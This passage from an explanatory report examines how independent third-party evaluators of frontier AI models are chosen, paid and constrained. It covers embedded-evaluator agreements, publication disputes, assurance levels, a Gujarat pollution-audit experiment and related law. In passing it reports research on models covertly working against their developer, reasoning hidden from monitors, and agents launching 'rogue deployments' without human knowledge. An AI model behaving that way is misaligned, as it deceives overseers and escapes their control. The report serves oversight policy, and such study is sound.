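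| Loyalty to colleagues | Her colleagues work elsewhere | She has friends at the developer, or shares an office with its staff |
| Limits on publication | The developer cannot discipline her | Her contract lets the developer approve or redact the report |

### The effect of choosing the evaluator

When companies choose their own evaluators, lenient evaluators can gain business even if nobody asks for leniency. Suppose 100 companies each hire one of two honest firms every year, and each firm starts with 50 clients. One firm resolves doubtful cases strictly and gives 40 per cent of its clients an unwelcome report, while the other gives 10 per cent of its clients an unwelcome report. If neither firm changes how it judges cases, and every client with an unwelcome report switches firms the next year, the strict firm falls to 35 clients after one year and eventually to about 20, leaving the lenient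 firm with about 80.

There are far fewer than 100 frontier developers, so each one matters more to an evaluator. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release. It narrowed its plans to fit, but then got four business days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

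If an independent organisation finds nothing alarming in four days of testing, that is weaker evidence of safety than the same result after twenty days. But the public can't take this into account if it hears only who tested the model and what they found, and not how long the test lasted.

People with the expertise to evaluate AI models often have ties to the companies that build them. The field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff of AI companies, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with such staff. Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case, told NPR that people with the right knowledge will probably have crossed paths during their careers. A rule against all such ties would exclude many of the people with the relevant expertise.

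### The embedded-evaluator pledges

Outside evaluators used to have much weaker rights. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not an audit. METR had signed non-disclosure agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and did not have enough access to evaluate the models properly. Nobody had formally agreed that its findings would inform a release decision.

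On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outsiders work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise of "employee-like access". Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes such embedded evaluators as people who watch models develop in training, follow release decisions, talk to employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. An embedded evaluator might have noticed that Anthropic's biological filters were not running on contractors' conversations.

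On 18 September, Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will fund Accenture directly because the work is urgent, though it believes the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

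Accenture has another reason to keep Anthropic happy. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. NPR says the group aims to get more businesses to adopt Anthropic's tools, and found no mention of the potential conflict of interest in either company's press release.

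On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on what would make embedded evaluators independent. They wanted evaluating organisations not to be owned or governed by a frontier company, not to do other significant commercial business with one, and not to receive any payment or reward that depends on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition. Its consultants help clients adopt Claude, so a damning report on the model could reduce the firm's sales. Accenture's size gives it some protection, because it could survive the loss of an evaluation contract more easily than a small non-profit could.

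### The dispute over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had spoken of "editorial independence". But in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. One said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

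The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. One source said the measures under discussion included having the developer's employees observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both would protect secrets, but employees are unlikely to criticise their managers to an evaluator while a colleague observes. An evaluator who can work for only one developer also has more to lose if that developer ends the arrangement.

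Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators until they had learned how its models operate. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information but was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

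OpenAI's reply resolves little, because a company that decides for itself what is confidential can remove the most damaging evidence from a report without rejecting it. The important details are how narrowly the contract defines confidential information and whether the evaluator may tell readers that something important is missing. A person who knew of earlier dealings told Reuters that information relevant to judging a model's risk can overlap with what companies consider trade secrets.

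Anthropic published more specific terms for METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute these publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

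Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits to METR. Withholding the architecture could cause problems. The dispute that preceded OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers began with a report that a new technique had made GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less visible. If Anthropic adopted a similar technique, METR would need to know its design to judge whether monitoring still worked, but the design would also be a valuable secret.

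Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information than METR but have similar publication rights. Those at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is at the lowest level, reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review. Building trust before sharing dangerous information is reasonable, but it gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic in the review.

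UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access better than its appointment, because a bank cannot choose its inspectors, whereas Anthropic agreed to have METR there.

### What OpenAI agreed in November

OpenAI signed its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares the terms of those agreements, as thezvi quotes and describes them, with the two non-profits' terms at Anthropic.

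| Evaluator | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | No veto, but narrow redactions that METR may dispute |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Narrow | Needs approval |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Models, records and monitoring results from that run | Subject to redaction |
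| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks | No public results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and correcting models during training | Internal workings of models | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

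None of the four has as much access to OpenAI as Altman's phrase suggested. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports her comments and explains that Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it but is not on the company's approved list. Employees with something awkward to disclose will probably not come forward under that rule.

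OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. This is a fair defence of a first attempt, but it is less convincing as a defence of the gap between the agreements and Altman's promise, since there were no standards when he made it either.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what evaluators examine. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine is not a neutral judge, but OpenAI's own terms support part of the criticism. OpenAI selected the training run that METR investigates, which limits METR's independence, although METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments within that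 run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed.

The narrow scopes also leave nobody with the task of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, as thezvi observes. All four organisations could do excellent work and still not learn that the company had skipped a test its framework required.

### Evaluators who refuse payment

METR has never accepted money from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. Foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK AI Security Institute support it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Few evaluators could easily copy this funding model. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised about $71 million in commitments.

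By contrast, OpenAI pays at least some evaluators with money or subsidised computing, according to Stan Ventures, and says that payment never depends on the results. This rules out a bonus for a good report, but evaluators can still hope for another contract, the same incentive as in the earlier example of clients moving to the lenient firm. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire declined, but the prospect of such a sale could influence an evaluator's judgement much more than a fee.

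METR accepts large amounts of free model use from AI companies and depends on their cooperation. For the pilot study described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their best internal models and to unpublished information. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which they run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make these deployments very hard to stop.

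The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements, but they could redact information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR disclosed that its need for good relationships affected how hard it contested redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

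Any company could also leave the pilot without METR telling the public. Suppose ten companies join a study like this and evaluators find serious problems at four. If two of the four withdraw silently, the published report covers eight companies and shows problems at two of them, or 25 per cent instead of 40. The evaluators could prevent this by publishing the list of participants on the first day.

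According to Reuters, METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report on the Hugging Face breach after hearing from OpenAI, and their concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents influenced what they wrote and redacted. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. Their candour makes the report more trustworthy, but it also shows that evaluators who refuse payment can still care about the developer's reaction.

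AFP reports that critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have also attacked METR's independence, pointing to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Donors who fear AI might prefer alarming findings, which could bias METR in the opposite direction. However, METR agreed that Anthropic's early models posed very little risk of sabotage, which is some evidence against a strong bias toward alarming findings.

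### Four levels of assurance

When outsiders evaluate a model, readers need some way to tell a four-day test from a thorough investigation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much a conclusion depends on trusting the company.

| Level | What auditors do | What they can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on the company's information | The system has certain properties, provided that the information is accurate | Yes, as the best of current practice |
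| AAL-2 | Use more non-public information and look at risks across the company | The company's practices support its claims, with less reliance on its word | Yes, as a near-term goal for leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted across more of the company's systems and processes | The claims hold even if some of the company's statements are unreliable | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Verify continuously, with methods designed to withstand deception | The company is not deceiving them about anything that matters | Not yet |

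Anthropic's lapse with its biological filters illustrates the differences. An AAL-1 auditor could attack the filter and find that it blocks dangerous requests. An AAL-2 auditor who also examined usage records and interviewed staff might discover that contractors' conversations bypassed it, but might still be deceived if the company had altered those records. An AAL-3 auditor would check more of the records against other evidence, and an AAL-4 auditor would have to be able to rule out a deception of this size.

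METR's access at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than most earlier evaluations, because it covers the company's practices as well as its models. The level also depends on what the evaluators do with their access. In the Hugging Face inquiry, METR and Redwood received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits. Mother Jones reports that the evaluators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers.

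Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and the industry. They also want audit conclusions to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Several contributors work for evaluators that would gain business from more auditing, so the proposal needs careful examination, though this is hardly a reason to reject it.

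### The audit experiment in Gujarat

There is unusually good evidence on what happens when auditors no longer depend on the firms they audit, though it comes from factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the existing rules, plants with a high potential for pollution had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator.

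In the experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system and left the other 240 to hire and pay their auditors as before. Under the new system, each plant received a randomly assigned auditor, who earned a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

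The results under the old system were largely made up. Auditors reported that about 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when the true figure was about 59 per cent. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. The new system made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. More honest reports would have achieved little by themselves. The theory of change also required plants to expect that the regulator, which could order them to close, might act on the reports.

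Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. But the experiment changed the assignment, the payment and the checking together, so it can't show how much a central pool would achieve if developers still chose their evaluators.

Back-checks could work for AI evaluations too. Suppose an evaluator reports 25 results and understates the danger in five of them. If another team repeats the tests behind five results chosen at random, it has a 71 per cent chance of including at least one of the faulty ones. The team would need access to the same version of the model and would have to allow for results that vary from one run to the next.

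The comparison is weaker where an evaluation depends on judgement. A technician can remeasure the smoke from a chimney, but no instrument measures whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help. Changing who pays should reduce the temptation to distort a result, but it will not provide a clear threshold or a better test.

### Pooled money, appointed auditors and compulsory insurance

The simplest reform is to have all developers contribute, perhaps in proportion to their revenue, to a fund that pays the evaluators. No evaluator would then lose income by displeasing one company. But the companies might jointly control the fund, and they share an interest in quick and lenient evaluations. Each company could also still choose its evaluator and limit the evaluator's access.

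A regulator could instead appoint the evaluators, ideally at random from a list of qualified organisations. This comes closest to the Gujarat system, and evaluators would not have to please developers to be chosen. But the field has only a few dozen organisations, so the list for a specialty such as biological weapons would be very short, and a random choice among three candidates who all know the developer's staff does not guarantee much independence. The regulator also has to resist pressure itself, since public employees can favour a company too, as managers at the Federal Aviation Administration did when they overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour.

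Many American proposals stop short of appointing evaluators. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes plans in which the state sets safety goals and licenses "independent verification organisations" to certify that developers meet them. Supporters argue that private specialists understand the technology better than officials and can update their standards faster. But developers would typically choose and pay the licensed organisation. Licensing can exclude incompetent and openly corrupt organisations while still leaving developers free to choose the most lenient of the rest.

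AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance because an insurer that underestimates a danger loses its own money. The insurer would therefore have a reason to demand good tests and charge careless developers more. This is an advantage over an auditor who is paid the same fee whether or not the model later causes a disaster.

An insurer's incentive to look for dangers is weakest for the disasters that frontier safety frameworks mainly address. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 billion. The expected harm is $11 million a year. If the policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer expects to pay only $1.1 million a year and has little financial reason to look for the larger danger. A higher limit would help, but no insurer could credibly promise to cover a catastrophe that would bankrupt it. Insurance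 therefore seems better suited to supplementing independent evaluation than to replacing it.

### What the law requires

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, which includes independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures. The accord is voluntary and does not specify how the evaluations should work, so a company can easily choose the terms on which it complies. OpenAI, for example, presented its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord.

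The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has already enacted a pilot scheme in which the state can approve up to five such organisations. A certificate from one of them would help a developer in court but not shield it completely. The California bill SB 813 went further and proposed to shield developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited private organisation's standards. Stronger legal protection gives developers more reason to look for an organisation that will certify them.

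California's SB 53, which also protects in-house evaluators who report certain dangers, mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must describe in its safety framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, but it can comply by reporting that they were hardly involved.

The European Union's AI Act does not require developers to use outside evaluators, according to NPR. But developers can sign the safety chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI as a way of showing that they comply with the act. Those that sign commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed, or they search early and cannot find anyone qualified. The field is small, so the second exception could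 become important, especially for a developer whose terms good evaluators refuse.
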